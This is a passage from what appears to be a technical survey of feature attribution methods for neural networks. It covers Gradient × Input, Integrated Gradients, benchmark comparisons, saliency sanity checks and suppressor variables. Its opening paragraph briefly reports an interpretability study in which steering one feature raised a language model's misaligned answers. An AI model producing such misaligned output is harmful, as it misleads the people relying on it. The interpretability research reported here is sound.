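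The same feature ranked first in both studies and was also the strongest feature for steering in both, raising misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%. It responds to emotionally charged political writing, and steering with it produced aggressive and extreme text.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing multiply the gradient by the activation because the gradient alone would also select features that could make an answer more likely but were not active on the prompt. They did not compare the product with the gradient alone, so their experiments don't test this distinction. Steering shows what a feature can do when someone changes it, which is what they say the gradient measures. Showing that the provocative feature caused the original bad answers would require removing it on those prompts and checking whether the answers became less likely.

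The formula also replaces the SAE feature's activation with the dot product a·d, which is easier to compute. Because feature directions overlap, this product can be above average even when the feature is off, so some of the scores may reflect neighbouring features instead.

### How the scores compare with real interventions

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests such scores by replacing the values of many components at once. It covers 12 combinations of a task and a model. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each example consists of two prompts with different correct answers. A method ranks the model's attention heads and feed-forward layers. The test keeps the top-ranked components unchanged, sets the others to their values from the second prompt, and measures the logit of the first prompt's answer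 minus that of the second's. This difference is scaled to be 0 when every component is replaced and 1 when none is.

The benchmark's main score is the area under this curve as the share of untouched components rises from 0.1% to 100%. Arora and colleagues add a second measure, *compactness*, which counts how often the first answer still beats the second and gives more weight to small sets of components. They report these averages on the validation examples (the first figure for actual replacement is the mean of their 12 separate results):

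| Method | Main score | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.25 | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Actually replacing each component in turn | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Attribution patching did no better than a random order on several of the 12 combinations. Directly measuring the quantity it estimates gives a much better ranking, so most of the shortfall comes from the linear approximation. But direct measurement takes 63,000 to 144,000 runs per task, while attribution patching needs one backward pass per example.

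For internal components, Integrated Gradients moves the embeddings step by step from one prompt to the other and averages each component's gradient along the way. On one task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the score was 0.25 with five steps, which is no better than chance, and 1.37 with ten. Going from 10 steps to 30 barely changed the average score. The benchmark's version multiplies the average gradient by the component's total change. Arora and colleagues call this mathematically incorrect for internal components, because their values need not change evenly along the way. The correct version multiplies each gradient by the component's change in that step, then adds up the results. In practice, the two versions scored almost the same (0.82 and 0.83 with five steps).

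Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP beat real interventions on the benchmark. Replacing one component at a time can miss components that back each other up. In the earlier example f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), a ranking by single removals puts both features at the bottom, while Integrated Gradients gives each of them 1/2. The benchmark removes many components together, so methods that give such components higher scores do better on it.

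Matryoshka Attribution learns its ranking by training on this test. At each training step, it picks a random number of components to keep, partly replaces the rest with their values from the second prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the first answer. Arora and colleagues prove that the first training step is, on average, a weighted form of Integrated Gradients, shifted so that the scores average zero. A version without further learning scored 1.33, close to ordinary Integrated Gradients, so the rest of the gain comes from adjusting the scores while other components are partly replaced.

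A score above 1 means the selected components favour the first answer more strongly than the whole model does, because the ranking has left out components that oppose it. Such a ranking is useful for finding what supports an answer, but it doesn't faithfully describe the full model's output. On compactness, which doesn't reward a larger margin, Matryoshka Attribution was only slightly ahead of Integrated Gradients with ten steps.

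The plain product did much better on smaller units. Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on four further arithmetic tasks, once with whole heads and layers and once with single neurons:

| Task | Whole components: product | Whole components: Integrated Gradients | Neurons: product | Neurons: Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.14 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Months | 0.14 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
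| Weekdays | 0.14 | 1.15 | 1.60 | 1.41 |
| Hours | 0.14 | 0.91 | 1.11 | 1.06 |

The product ranked whole components slightly worse than a random order, which scored 0.17 to 0.18, but it ranked neurons at least as well as Integrated Gradients. The size of the units probably matters, although the neuron test also differed by giving each token its own scores. A feed-forward layer's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' activations, so its attribution-patching score is the sum of their scores, and large positive and negative scores can cancel. Replacing a whole layer is also a much bigger change than replacing one neuron, and gradients are less reliable for big changes. In the main benchmark too, the weaker gradient methods' scores differed from Matryoshka Attribution's mostly for feed-forward layers, not attention heads.

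## Do the scores reflect what the model learned and how it responds when features are removed?

If a score explains a model, it should change when the model changes. Many people also expect a feature's score to match the effect of removing that feature. Researchers have tested input scores for both properties, mostly on image classifiers and mostly between 2017 and 2022. In 2026, researchers repeated some of these tests on newer networks.

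### Maps from networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down until no trained weights were left. They compared the network's saliency maps before and after. They tested Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST).

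For Gradient × Input, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The maps changed little visually. In one example, a bird's shape was still recognisable after several blocks of the Inception network had random weights. The rank correlation between the old and new maps also showed this similarity when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores. When they included the signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

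The plain gradient passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, which also sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the network's weights were random.

In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks had memorised the labels and did no better than chance on new images. Their Gradient × Input maps differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels, particularly in their signs, but the digit or item of clothing still stood out. An analyst who saw only the map could mistake it for a legitimate explanation.

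### Why the object stays visible

Five pixels are enough to show the cause. The two gradients below have nothing to do with each other:

| Pixel value | Gradient, trained | Gradient, random | Score, trained | Score, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | −3 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |

Both maps are blank at the first three pixels, faint at the fourth and strong at the fifth. They look much the same in a heatmap that shows only the sizes of the scores, although the signs are opposite at the fourth and fifth pixels. Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied real inputs by random vectors instead of gradients. They concluded that the structure of the input dominates the product, especially when most of the input is zero.

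Convolutional networks add a second cause, which affects the gradient itself. These networks apply the same small filter at every position in the image. For a network that sums the outputs of one such layer, Adebayo and colleagues show that the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which of the nine units around that pixel are on. The gradient is constant in a uniform area, where the same units are on around every pixel, and changes at an edge, where the pattern of units changes. Edges therefore appear in the map whether or not the filter is trained.

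In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed Integrated Gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input's difference from the reference, while randomising an Inception network. Without the multiplication, the visual similarity to the original map was only about half as high.

They then repeated the test on text, with a BERT model trained to classify film reviews. The typical similarity was close to zero for both versions. A word's embedding has no visible outline, and summing each token's positive and negative products cancels much of the input's contribution. The samples were small (ten inputs for the averaged results), but this explanation is convincing, and it suggests that the leftover outline is mainly a problem with images. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at explanations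 with and without the multiplier, which takes almost no extra computation.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, objected to the way an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had compared the maps. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. With a black reference, those pixels score zero for every network, and the shared zeros inflate the rank correlation once the signs are gone. Suppose a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the sizes of the other scores are unrelated. With many pixels, the rank correlation of the sizes is then

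3p / (3p + (1 − p)²).

For p = 0.5 this is 0.86, and for p = 0.8 it is 0.98. Two maps that share only the black background can therefore look almost identical by this measure.

Sundararajan and Taly recalculated the correlation for Integrated Gradients on 50 digits. Without the black pixels, it dropped to about 0.4 after they randomised the output layer. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors gives 0.42, so pixel brightness accounts for the remaining correlation. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero. They tested only Integrated Gradients, but the argument also applies to Gradient × Input, which gives every zero pixel a score of zero. The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports the correlation with and without signs.

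The sign is part of a Gradient × Input score, so the signed comparison is fairer, and by that standard the scores depend on what the network learned. However, a heatmap that shows only the sizes of the scores can still look convincing for a network that has learned nothing.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a method can also do well on this test for bad reasons. They prove that pure noise gets nearly the best possible result, because two noisy maps have nothing in common. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, and multiplying them by the input does not remove the noise. In their experiments, Gradient × Input did better than Guided Backpropagation on the randomisation test. They then covered parts of each image with patches from a blurred copy and measured how well the scores matched the change in the prediction.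 Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP did clearly better than Gradient × Input on this second test.

Binder and colleagues also explain why a good map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. They treat the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g the upper ones. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output respond to it, so the pixel should score zero before and after g is randomised. In a ResNet-34, which has residual connections, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were still correlated, so the model had partly stayed the same.

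The task can also affect whether a method passes the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network's map may highlight the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, and a trained network's map should highlight it too. So they added a second object, a rectangle or a circle, to some of the images, and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Each trained network's maps highlighted the object it had to identify and differed from a random network's maps. This was also true for Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test.

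They did not include Gradient × Input, but their design would suit it well because both objects are bright, so multiplying by the image cannot by itself give the relevant one higher scores.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeats the original test on newer software and networks, and some methods still fail it. On VGG-16, ε-LRP maps kept a rank correlation of 0.34 (ignoring the sign) after full randomisation. In a ReLU network such as VGG-16, ε-LRP equals Gradient × Input if ε is small and the rule counts the biases, so Gradient × Input would probably give a similar result. The paper also compares the paths along which its own attribution methods pass scores back through the network. The distribution of these paths changed sharply as soon as the first layer was randomised, even for images whose maps stayed similar. Adding up the scores of all the paths at each pixel therefore loses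 some information about the model.

### Comparing the scores with removals

Randomisation tests show whether a score depends on the model, but a score that does can still be inaccurate. Ancona and colleagues proposed comparing scores with removal effects for groups of different sizes. A method has *Sensitivity-n* if, for every group of n features, the group's scores add up to the change in output when all n features are set to zero. For n = 1, each score must equal the feature's removal effect. When n is the total number of features, the condition is completeness.

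In the two-unit network at (4, 1), the Gradient × Input scores of 8 and −1 pass for n = 2 because they sum to the output of 7. They fail for n = 1, where each score must equal the effect of removing its feature, because those effects are 1 and −1. No pair of scores can pass for both values of n, since 1 and −1 sum to 0 instead of 7.

The same idea is behind a general result from Ancona and colleagues, who state that Gradient × Input, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and single-feature removal all have Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear. The condition for n = 1 requires each score to equal the effect of removing that feature alone. If removing several features together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects, those scores fail the condition for a group of that size.

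The argument requires features to interact, which is a stronger condition than nonlinearity. The model ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) is nonlinear, but its features don't interact. All five methods give feature i the score ReLU(x_i), and all pass for both group sizes. This exception hardly matters in practice, because features interact in nearly every useful network.

Since no method can pass for every n when features interact, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method came to passing. For each input and each n, they picked 100 random groups of n features, removed each group, and calculated the correlation between the groups' summed scores and the changes in output. They averaged the results over about 1,000 inputs per dataset and varied n from 1 to about 80% of the features. The networks included digit classifiers with four kinds of activation function, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10,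 Inception v3, and two classifiers for film reviews.

Single-feature removal has a perfect correlation at n = 1 by definition, but its correlation decreased as the groups got larger. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were better for large groups, where interactions matter more. In some networks, such as a fully connected digit classifier with tanh units, Gradient × Input came closer to single-feature removal than the other gradient-based methods. The gradient at the input was apparently close to the average gradient as only one pixel moved to zero. This doesn't hold for every network, as the two-unit example shows.

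On Inception v3, the largest network in the comparison, all the gradient-based methods predicted even the sign of the effect poorly. Their maps had a lot of fine-grained noise, with positive and negative scores side by side. A negative score for a single pixel in such a network is therefore weak evidence that the pixel lowers the output.

An image of a zero shows why no method is best for every group size. Ancona and colleagues removed its pixels in order, highest score first. At first, the output changed faster with the ranking from single-feature removal. After about 20 pixels, it changed more with the ranking from Integrated Gradients, which gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit. They suggest that removing one pixel from this space matters little while its neighbours remain, but removing many together changes the output a lot.

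The correlations also don't measure whether the scores are the right size. A method that doubles every score, as Gradient × Input does for the average of squared features, still gets a correlation of 1. High correlations therefore support using the scores to compare groups of features within one example, but they don't show that a score of 3 means a change of 3.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

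Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a stronger negative result for methods that are both complete and linear. Here, *linear* means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, satisfy both conditions.

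The theorem is about a user who looks at a feature's score to decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. The user's rule has one success rate for models that fit the first description and another for models that fit the second, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. According to the theorem, these two rates can't add up to more than 1, a total the user could reach by tossing a coin.

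The two main conditions are that the reference lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and that the set of possible models is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. The proof keeps the model unchanged near the input and alters it further away to give the score any desired value.

Two models with a single feature show how this works at x = 3, with a zero reference:

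| | Model A: ReLU(x − 1) | Model B: 1.5 ReLU(x) − 2.5 ReLU(x − 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Output at x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope at x = 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Score from any complete method | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × Input | 3 | −3 |

A complete method must assign the whole change in output to the only feature. That change is 2 for both models, so you can't tell from the score that a small increase in x raises the output of A and lowers that of B. Gradient × Input distinguishes the two models, so the theorem can't apply to it.

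Checking the definitions confirms this. Gradient × Input is linear in the required sense, but it is generally not complete in networks with biases. It is complete, with a zero reference, in ReLU networks without biases, but those networks don't satisfy the richness condition. With a single positive feature, they can only compute a straight line through the origin, so they can't represent A or B.

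Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient can reliably answer one question that complete and linear methods can't: whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature. Gradient × Input inherits this ability whenever the feature isn't zero, because dividing the score by the feature's value gives back the gradient. (What counts as sufficiently small has to depend on the model, although the proposition fixes the distance in advance for all models. A flat line and a parabola at its lowest point both have a gradient of zero, but a steep enough parabola rises noticeably within any fixed distance.)

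Dividing the score by the feature's value is essential if the feature can be negative, because the score and the gradient have opposite signs when the value is negative. The sign of the gradient, rather than the sign of the score, indicates which way to change the feature.

None of this makes Gradient × Input the better method overall. Setting x to zero lowers the output of both models by 2. The complete score is therefore exactly right about removal and uninformative about the slope, while Gradient × Input gives the correct slope but the wrong removal effect, with the wrong sign for B. (With several interacting features, complete scores can be wrong about removal too, as the Sensitivity-n argument shows.)

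Bilodeau and colleagues checked whether ordinary trained networks are as bad as the worst case. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset and 20 examples per network. For each example, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. They then tested whether the scores could predict whether raising the feature was better than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

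SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and two related methods were sometimes much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The comparison did not include Gradient × Input. Its results on the second task would probably have differed from the gradient's, because a feature with a small gradient can still get a high score if its input is large.

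These questions can be answered, but only by running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the feature to several random values within the range of interest and checking whether the output changes. If there is a limit on how fast the output can change, a large enough effect must cover a minimum share of the range, so testing enough random values will eventually reveal it. For example, if ten features change together and may vary by 5%, and the output can change no faster than the input, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations detect a 1% change in output over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but a handful is enough for a single feature.

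### Deletion benchmarks in 2026

Recent benchmarks have mostly kept the older idea of removing features in order of their scores. *Playing the Network Backward* includes one for ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images, with 565 test images from 50 ImageNet classes. *Pixel flipping* removes the highest-scoring pixels first and measures the area under the curve of the output, so a lower number is better. The table gives this area for the first 20% of pixels, together with the share of the attribution that falls on the labelled object:

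| Method | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Share on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8.08 | 0.411 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.02 | 0.517 |
| KernelSHAP | 7.50 | 0.565 |
| LRP-γ | 6.64 | 0.644 |
| AttnLRP | 6.43 | 0.644 |
| Routing Game (the paper's own method) | 7.48 | 0.711 |

The plain gradient ranks last on both measures. AttnLRP is best at pixel flipping, consistent with its earlier results on language models. These results don't isolate the effect of multiplying by the input, because the table has no row for plain gradient × input and AttnLRP also changes the gradient.

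The best method also differs between the two columns. The Routing Game puts more of its score on the object than any other method, but removing its top pixels affects the output less than removing AttnLRP's. The table shows versions selected for how well they located the object, but even with settings chosen for removal, the Routing Game only reached 6.78. So a map that matches a person's outline of the object may leave out surroundings that the network uses.

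Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, compare methods on tables, text and images with a measure that combines two removals. One removes the k% of features with the lowest scores, which should do little harm. The other removes the remaining features, which have the highest scores and should do a lot. The coefficient is

(k/100) × (performance after the first removal − performance after the second) / original performance.

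For example, suppose a model is right 90% of the time. Without the lowest-scoring 80% of the features, it is right 85% of the time, and without the highest-scoring 20%, it is right 40% of the time. The coefficient is 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.40)/0.90 = 0.4. The factor k/100, here 0.8, makes the coefficient higher for a method that can identify many features as unnecessary.

Integrated Gradients performed best overall in these tests and consistently beat simpler gradient-based methods. This does not contradict the near-random results of Bilodeau and colleagues, who studied small changes to one feature. Removing many features at once involves a large move towards the reference, which is what Integrated Gradients measures. Oliva and Lago-Fernández also found that the quality of the explanations depended on the type of data and the network, so Integrated Gradients may not be the best choice for a particular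 model.

### Removal can create inputs unlike any in the data

In any removal test, the output may change because the altered input is unlike the training data, rather than because useful evidence is gone. A photograph missing a fifth of its pixels may have this problem. Binder and colleagues described such images as outlier-like and used blurred patches to stay closer to real images. Oliva and Lago-Fernández also found that blurring reduced artefacts on ImageNet.

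How features are removed can change the result. Ancona and colleagues covered the same photograph with grey squares of different sizes, and only large squares produced a map that focused on the main object. In their digit experiments, zero was grey, so "removing" a black background pixel by setting it to zero added a grey dot to the image.

Training doesn't settle how a model should respond when a feature is removed. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading, so x₁ = x₂ in all the data. The models 5x₁ − 3x₂ and x₁ + x₂ then give the same output for every real input. At (1, 1), the removal effects are (5, −3) for the first model and (1, 1) for the second. Gradient × Input matches both exactly because both models are linear. But these effects depend on each model's output at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Those inputs never occur in the data, so the data doesn't constrain either model's output there.

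The scores in this example describe the models accurately, but they can't show that the difference between 5 and −3 matters for any input the model will receive. This is a reason to prefer removals that produce realistic inputs, such as replacing one letter of a DNA sequence with another, and to check whether the ranking of methods stays the same under a second way of removing features. Ancona and colleagues mention a more realistic approach for images, which averages over plausible contents for the missing patch, but they rejected it as extremely slow and only marginally better than a fixed reference.

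### Why agreement between methods proves little

Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference multiply the same input by their respective gradients, so part of the agreement between their scores is built in and doesn't confirm either method. This part can be large. With Sundararajan and Taly's random vectors, the sizes of the scores had a correlation of 0.42 although the multipliers were unrelated, and including the black pixels would raise it to nearly 1.

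The rest of the agreement depends on how much the gradient changes between the reference and the input. In a ReLU network without biases, the two methods agree perfectly, whether or not their scores match the effect of removing a feature. In the two-unit network at (4, 1), both give x₁ a score eight times its removal effect.

Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients can also agree when their scores are right. In the nearly linear film-review classifier that Ancona and colleagues tested, the scores predicted the effect of removing features almost perfectly for groups of nearly every size. The removal tests are the evidence for this, not the agreement, because the two methods would have agreed just as well in a bias-free ReLU network with strong interactions.

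The problem is most serious where nobody knows the correct scores. Rahman, Shuva and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation*, trained networks to predict children's cognitive test scores from brain scans and information such as age, parental education and household income. Their best combination of networks explained about 22% of the variation in fluid cognition, while the non-imaging information alone could explain about 14%. They used gradient-based attribution to find the inputs that the networks emphasised, but caution that it can't establish biological validity or causal mechanisms.

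If Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients ranked the inputs of such a network almost identically, this would mostly show that the choice between them matters little for that network. Any error the two methods share would remain in both rankings. Removing inputs is a better check and can take little computation. For one participant, setting the ten highest-scoring inputs to their reference values, first one at a time and then all together, takes eleven runs of the network. The single removals test the individual scores, and the joint removal tests whether their sum can be trusted for the group.

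## Does a high score mean that the feature carries information about the target?

A feature with a high Gradient × Input score may be unrelated to the *target*, which is what the model learns to predict, such as a diagnosis. The model may give the feature weight because it cancels noise in another feature. The score can therefore mislead someone who wants to learn about the data, even if it exactly matches the effect of removing the feature.

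Suppose one electrode records a brain signal s plus a disturbance d, and a second electrode records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

If the signal and the disturbance are independent, x₂ alone is useless for predicting s. The best model is nevertheless f = x₁ − x₂, because the subtraction leaves exactly s. The scores depend heavily on the disturbance, although the output doesn't:

| Signal | Disturbance | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Output |
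|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −5 | −4 | 5 | 1 |

A feature like x₂, which has no relation to the target but improves the prediction, is a *suppressor variable*. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use this example to warn against treating a model's weights as a map of where a brain signal comes from. In the extreme case, a surgeon who relied on such a map might cut the wrong tissue. Multiplying the weights by the input doesn't remove this danger. Gotsopoulos and colleagues (2018) cite a brain-imaging study from 2005 that used this product.

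A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ on channel 1 but not on channel 2, yet the best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight. The class label correlates 0.83 with channel 1, 0.04 with channel 2 and 0.92 with the classifier's output.

### Weights and signal patterns

The weights describe how to recover the signal from the measurements. Haufe and colleagues contrast them with the *pattern*, which describes how the signal appears in the measurements. In the electrode example, the weights are (1, −1), but the pattern is (1, 0) because raising the signal by 1 raises x₁ by 1 and leaves x₂ unchanged. The weights differ from the pattern because they also have to cancel the noise.

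For a linear model with the output ŝ = w·x, this formula converts the weights into a pattern a:

a = Σw / Var(ŝ), or a_i = Cov(x_i, ŝ) / Var(ŝ).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. If the signal has variance 1 and the disturbance has variance 25, then x₁ has variance 26, x₂ has variance 25, and their covariance is 25. The first entry of Σw is 26 − 25 = 1 and the second is 25 − 25 = 0. The output equals the signal, so its variance is 1 and the pattern is (1, 0), as it should be.

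Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which the signal made up only a tenth of the data. The weights of three classifiers had correlations of 0.44 to 0.76 with the true pattern, and the converted patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. But the covariance of each channel with the target matched the true pattern just as well, without any classifier. For ordinary least-squares regression, the conversion and the covariance give the same pattern up to scale. In that case, the pattern describes the data and can be computed without the model, which suits a scientist but does little to explain what one model does differently from another.

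Brain researchers still use the conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings, and *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to connections between brain regions.

### From linear models to neural networks

In 2016, Kindermans and colleagues pointed out that the same problem arises in every unit of a neural network, because the unit's weights also have to cancel noise. They showed that Gradient × Input implicitly assumes that the whole input is signal, which explains why noise made its digit maps worse. They expected this assumption to be safer in higher layers, where less noise remains.

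Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, split the product into a part from the signal and a part from the noise. With a signal of 1 and a disturbance of 5, the split is

(6, −5) = (1, 0) + (5, −5).

The second part sums to zero, so it doesn't affect the output, but it dominates the scores. PatternAttribution removes it by replacing each weight w_i with w_i a_i during the backward pass. In the example, this gives (1, 0). For ReLU units, the method estimates one pattern for positive weighted sums and another for negative ones.

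A test of the maps on VGG-16 covered the highest-scoring patches of each image first. The network's confidence fell fastest, by a large margin, when the scores came from PatternAttribution. A version with a single pattern per unit, which is closer to the original formula, did worse than plain Gradient × Input, so the formula doesn't automatically carry over to networks. The test measures how the network responds, not whether the patches contain information about the target.

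Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapt the conversion to single predictions. Their method, PatternLocal, approximates the model around one input by a linear model, then applies the covariance formula to nearby examples. They illustrate it with two independent signals and a disturbance:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d.

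The target is whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, and the model (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) computes their product. For s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and d = 3, the input is (5, −2, 3) and the gradient is (1, 2, 1), so Gradient × Input gives the suppressor x₃ a score of 3. If the signals and the disturbance each have variance 1, the covariance formula turns the gradient into the pattern (1, 2, 0), up to scale.

Gjølbye and colleagues derive this zero for any neighbourhood, but their derivation uses the whole dataset's covariances. Close to one input, the features vary less and their correlations weaken. With normally distributed data, weighting the examples by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 gives a pattern proportional to (7, 11, 2). As the neighbourhood shrinks, the pattern approaches the gradient again. The neighbourhood must therefore be small enough for the linear approximation but large enough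 to show how the noise is correlated. The compromise seems to work in practice, since PatternLocal consistently beat other methods on a benchmark of 40,000 images of simple shapes hidden in noise.

### Tests on data with known suppressors

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the target. To test methods against this standard, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each with 64 pixels. The class affected the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, unrelated to the class, affected the upper left and upper right corners, so the upper right pixels were suppressors.

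They trained linear classifiers at five signal strengths and measured how well each method's scores separated informative pixels from the rest (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). At the highest strength, where the classifiers were almost always right, the covariance pattern and PatternAttribution came close to 1, LIME and a method that shuffles each feature's values stayed around 0.6, and LRP was in between. One of the two LRP rules they tested is exactly Gradient × Input in a linear model, and it gave the suppressors in the upper right more importance than the informative pixels in the lower left.

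The best methods produced nearly the same map for a single image as for the average over all images, and their maps barely resembled the image they were supposed to explain. Correcting for suppressors therefore partly turned the per-example scores back into global ones.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores for a two-feature problem by hand. Feature 1 contains the class and noise, and feature 2 only noise. If the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c, the best weights have the ratio

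w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂.

With c = 0.8, s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times the size of the informative feature's. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score. Accuracy also falls when the suppressor is missing, so methods that score suppressors highly do better on deletion benchmarks.

The methods that gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero all use the correlations in the training data. But using these correlations doesn't guarantee a zero score. A version of Shapley values that accounts for them still gave the suppressor a nonzero score, which depended on the other feature's value.

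In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In a second, half of each class had it, and in a third, none did. The AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of networks trained on the first version fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common in both classes, which shows that they had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut.

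All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of network, including those trained without watermarks, so a highlighted watermark is poor evidence of a shortcut. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in the importance of that area, compared with at most 3% for whether the watermark had been related to the class during training.

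This doesn't prove that the maps misdescribed the networks. Adding watermarks to half of the test images lowered the AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks from 0.90 to 0.87, so the watermark affected their outputs. Clark and colleagues also used absolute values, which discard the sign, the part of the score that responded best in the randomisation tests. But the watermark received much less importance when they coded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones, as expected from methods that multiply by the input.

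An uninformative feature can also score high for reasons other than noise cancellation. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) made images with a digit and a meaningless square, one above the other in random order. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both. They attribute this to "feature leakage", in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. The gradients of networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations highlighted only the digit.

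### Informative features with scores near zero

The opposite error occurs when a second feature repeats information from the first. Suppose x₁ is a thermometer reading and x₂ is a copy of that reading with random error added. The best model ignores x₂, so x₂ scores zero in every example, even though it may predict the temperature almost as well. The covariance formula corrects this too. With f = x₁, each feature's covariance with the output equals the variance of x₁, so the pattern is (1, 1).

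If the two readings are identical, the data don't determine how to divide the weight between them. Penalising the squared weights during training divides it equally, while penalising their absolute values (the *lasso*) often gives it all to one feature. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers groups of correlated features that are interchangeable in the data, and assumes that chance in training can make any of them the most important. A ranking that is faithful to each trained model then can't stay the same across models.

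One remedy is to score correlated features together, as *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) does with its own measure. For Gradient × Input, one can add their scores. The twin-sensor models 5x₁ − 3x₂ and x₁ + x₂ give different scores at (1, 1), but both pairs sum to 2. For the electrodes, which have a correlation of 0.98, the scores sum to 1 in every row of the table, the same as the signal. However, the sum no longer shows which electrode picked up the signal.

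### Is the suppressor's score wrong?

A defender of Gradient × Input can reply that −5 is the correct score for x₂. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 1 to 6, so the score equals the removal effect. A score of zero would wrongly suggest that the model ignores the second electrode. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, likewise derives its correct answers from how each model works, relative to a reference input. A method can therefore do well on this benchmark and badly on the one by Wilming and colleagues without contradiction.

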